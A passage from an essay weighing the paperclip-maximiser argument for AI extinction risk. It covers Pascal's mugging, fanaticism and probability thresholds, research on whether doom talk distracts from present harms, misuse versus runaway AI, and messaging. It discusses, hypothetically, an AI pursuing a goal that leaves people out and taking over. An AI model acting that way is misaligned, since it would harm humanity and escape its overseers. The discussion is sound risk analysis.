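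10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 1,000 days

and Pascal hands over the wallet. The mugger hasn't offered any evidence. He has only named a bigger number, and he can come back tomorrow with another.

The same trick would work on a paperclip maximiser, because it would give up everything it had for even a tiny chance of enough paperclips. Someone who argues about the machine by always following expected value, however small the probability, is reasoning the same way the machine does.

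The mugging is a problem for arguments about extinction mainly when they include future people. If we count only people alive now, an extinction probability of 10⁻¹⁵ means 0.0000083 expected deaths, which is negligible. If we also count 10³⁰ future lives that extinction would prevent, the same probability means an expected loss of 10¹⁵ lives, more than 100,000 times the present population. Almost any project with some conceivable effect on the distant future could then take priority over saving people today.

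One remedy is to lower the probability as the promised reward grows. If Pascal gives a promise of N happy days a probability of 1 ÷ (1,000 × N), its expected value is a thousandth of a happy day however large N is. Another is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. A third is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which comes closest to the ordinary dismissal of the paperclip scenario.

### Rounding down to zero

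Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends this third remedy. The idea is much older. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1714 to solve a puzzle about a game in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. The casino pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The chance that the game ends on toss n is 1 ÷ 2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible ending adds $1 to the expected value:

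$1 + $1 + $1 + … = infinity

An expected-value reasoner should therefore pay any price to play, even though half of all games pay only $2. If we ignore every ending with a probability below one in a thousand, only the first nine are left and the game is worth $9. With a threshold of one in a million, it is worth $19.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists several objections to leaving out improbable states of the world. The most relevant to the paperclip maximiser is that whether a state falls below a probability threshold depends on how we describe it. In the earlier example of a thousand arbitrary goals, each had a one-in-10,000 chance of wiping out humanity. Someone who ignores anything below one in 5,000 would dismiss every goal when considering them separately, but not when grouping them as a single outcome with a 10% probability.

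A threshold also makes people ignore differences between outcomes below it. A person who ignores any probability under one in 10,000 will be indifferent between a one-in-20,000 risk and a one-in-20-billion risk. They won't care whether an outcome that unlikely would kill one person or everybody. They will refuse to pay a cent for a ticket with a one-in-20,000 chance of winning a billion dollars.

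Ignoring low probabilities is also a problem when a risk is repeated. A single car journey might carry a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash that a seatbelt would prevent. A driver who rounded that down to zero on every trip would never wear one, but over 50,000 trips the chance adds up to nearly 5%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is sensible, but denies that this justifies any sacrifice, however large, for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff.

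Some philosophers would rather let tiny probabilities guide their decisions than ignore them. Hayden Wilkinson published an extended defence of this view, known as *fanaticism*, in 2022. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to avoid. Suppose you are certain to save one life, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving ten instead. That seems a good trade, and so does another on the same terms, with ten times as many lives for 99% of the previous chance. After 1,375 such trades, the chance of saving anybody is just under one in a million, but success would save 10¹³⁷⁵ lives.

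You then have three uncomfortable options. You can accept the final gamble, which is *reckless*. You can refuse one of the trades, which is *timid*, because you would turn down a vastly greater prize to avoid a slight fall in the odds. Or you can accept every trade and still prefer the certain life to the final gamble, which makes your preferences circular. Beckstead and Thomas describe similar problems for bad outcomes.

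Nobody has found a threshold that escapes all these objections. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that we sometimes have good reasons, based on what we can know, to round very low probabilities down to zero. That seems most reasonable when no evidence distinguishes a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻⁵⁰. It doesn't help a critic who wants to ignore a risk that many experts put at 1% or more.

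### Why advocates reject the comparison with the mugger

Most people who worry about AI deny that they are asking anyone to act on tiny probabilities. The journalist Dylan Matthews accused them of this after a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Attendees had told him that reducing AI risk was enormously important even if the chance of success was arbitrarily small. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* replies that Yudkowsky presented Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice, and that MIRI had rejected such reasoning years earlier. Matthews doubted that anyone could tell a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success from a 10⁻⁵⁰ one, but the response argues that he gave no reason to think the chance was below even one in a hundred.

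Matthews wasn't inventing the argument, though. One reader who had attended the same conference reported hearing it there too.

Two probabilities are easily confused here. One is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which most published estimates put well above mugging levels. The other is the chance that a particular person's work prevents it. Suppose the risk is 5%, and that a thousand researchers can together remove a hundredth of it. Each researcher's share is

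0.05 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000005

or one chance in 2 million of averting extinction. That is small, but the response quotes an estimate that a volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between a one-in-100,000 and a one-in-10-million chance of swinging the result. People may think campaigning is a waste of time, but they don't usually call it Pascal's mugging. If the risk itself were only one in a million, the researcher's chance would fall to one in 100 billion, and the comparison with the mugger would be much fairer.

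The hundredth is the number with the least support in this calculation. One of the response's readers asked for evidence that superintelligence is likely, that it would be bad for humanity, and that anyone has a credible chance of changing the outcome. The reply conceded that the last of these was harder to show. It cited books, donations and meetings with governments, but not yet a method for making AI safe. This is a better objection than the one about small probabilities, because spending money on a large risk is a poor use of it if nobody can reduce the risk. The risk would still be worth discussing, if only to find out whether anyone can reduce it.

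*Big Bang, Low Bar* also rejects the comparison with the mugger, arguing that the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". Its main principle is that the worse a possible outcome, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The paper suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

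The principle is sensible, but it can't hold without limit. If a one-in-10-million chance of losing 200 passengers is worth guarding against, and the probability that justifies precautions falls in proportion to the number of lives at stake, then we should guard against a chance of about one in 400 trillion of losing everyone. A threshold that low brings back the problem of the mugger. The paper's answer is to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which distinguishes leading AI researchers from the mugger. That doesn't settle what to do when experts disagree, as they do about AI.

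### Does talk of doom distract people?

Even a discussion that takes little effort uses time that people could spend on something else. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that nobody could rule catastrophe out. Floridi calls the fear of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting" and a preoccupation of rich countries, when some 2.2 billion people lack safely managed drinking water.

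This objection rests on the claim that discussing extinction takes something away from other problems, and researchers can check that claim. It doesn't depend on the scenario being improbable.

Critics claim that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones. Swoboda and colleagues examined this argument in 2025 and found little support for any of these causal claims. Executives were already powerful, for example, and tobacco and energy executives used their influence to play risks down. California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and other present harms, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

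The paper also cites evidence that interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches and funding, held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because interest in everything about AI was growing, and interest in AI ethics might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so a reader may want evidence from elsewhere as well. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data helps with present harms but might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

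Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individuals directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

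The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If worry were a fixed quantity, ratings of present harms should have fallen. Here is what happened to them:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
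| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| How likely they are | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 is clearly more than chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. The −0.42 came very close and is the only result that looks like distraction, but it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them.

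These results are strong evidence against the idea that a headline about extinction makes the average reader forget about bias, but we can't learn much from them about institutions. A participant can rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

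### Is misuse by people the nearer danger?

Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, said in September 2026 that he was less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have equally powerful, friendly AIs to help them fight back.

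He believes that an intelligent machine would value humanity, but he doesn't say why. The paperclip maximiser was meant to challenge that assumption. His comparison may still be right, because misuse requires only a capable tool and a malicious person, and both already exist. One expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise thinks the most pressing current risk is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

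Even if misuse is the nearer and more likely danger, it isn't the only one. If misuse has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and a runaway machine has a 2% chance, misuse should probably come first, but the machine still accounts for a third of the danger. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that we can prevent disasters from AI by guarding against ordinary human recklessness and malice, and so needn't spend much on takeover scenarios. They accept that such precautions would prevent many disasters, but reply that we may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which kinds of recklessness matter most.

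The two dangers can also call for different remedies. An AI that reliably does what its user asks would help greatly against the paperclip problem, but it would also help a murderer. An AI that refuses harmful requests would hinder the murderer, but its builders would still have to make sure its own goals were safe. Preparing for only one of the dangers could make the other worse.

### What an odd example costs

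Advocates also have reason to be careful with the paperclip example, because listeners may stop taking them seriously. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The team checked this by testing messages on 1,063 people. The research is about extinction warnings in general, so it is only indirect evidence about paperclips, but a machine that makes paperclips endlessly is even further from most people's lives.

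Vivid examples can also mislead the people who use them. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that the stories in books like Bostrom's make runaway AI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

Blander language has a drawback too. On Practical Ethics, Sandberg suggests that researchers could call their subject "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions". Newspapers wouldn't illustrate that with a killer robot, but the public and funders probably wouldn't care about it. He thinks the best method is to lead listeners from one sensible claim to the next until they reach a conclusion they would once have found silly. He admits that this can take a lifetime and doesn't fit into a soundbite.

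The paperclip maximiser fits into a soundbite. In a seminar, there is time to explain that the paperclips stand for any goal that leaves people out, so the oddness of the example does little harm and helps students remember the point. A headline has no room for that explanation, and readers may think that experts are literally worried about paperclips.
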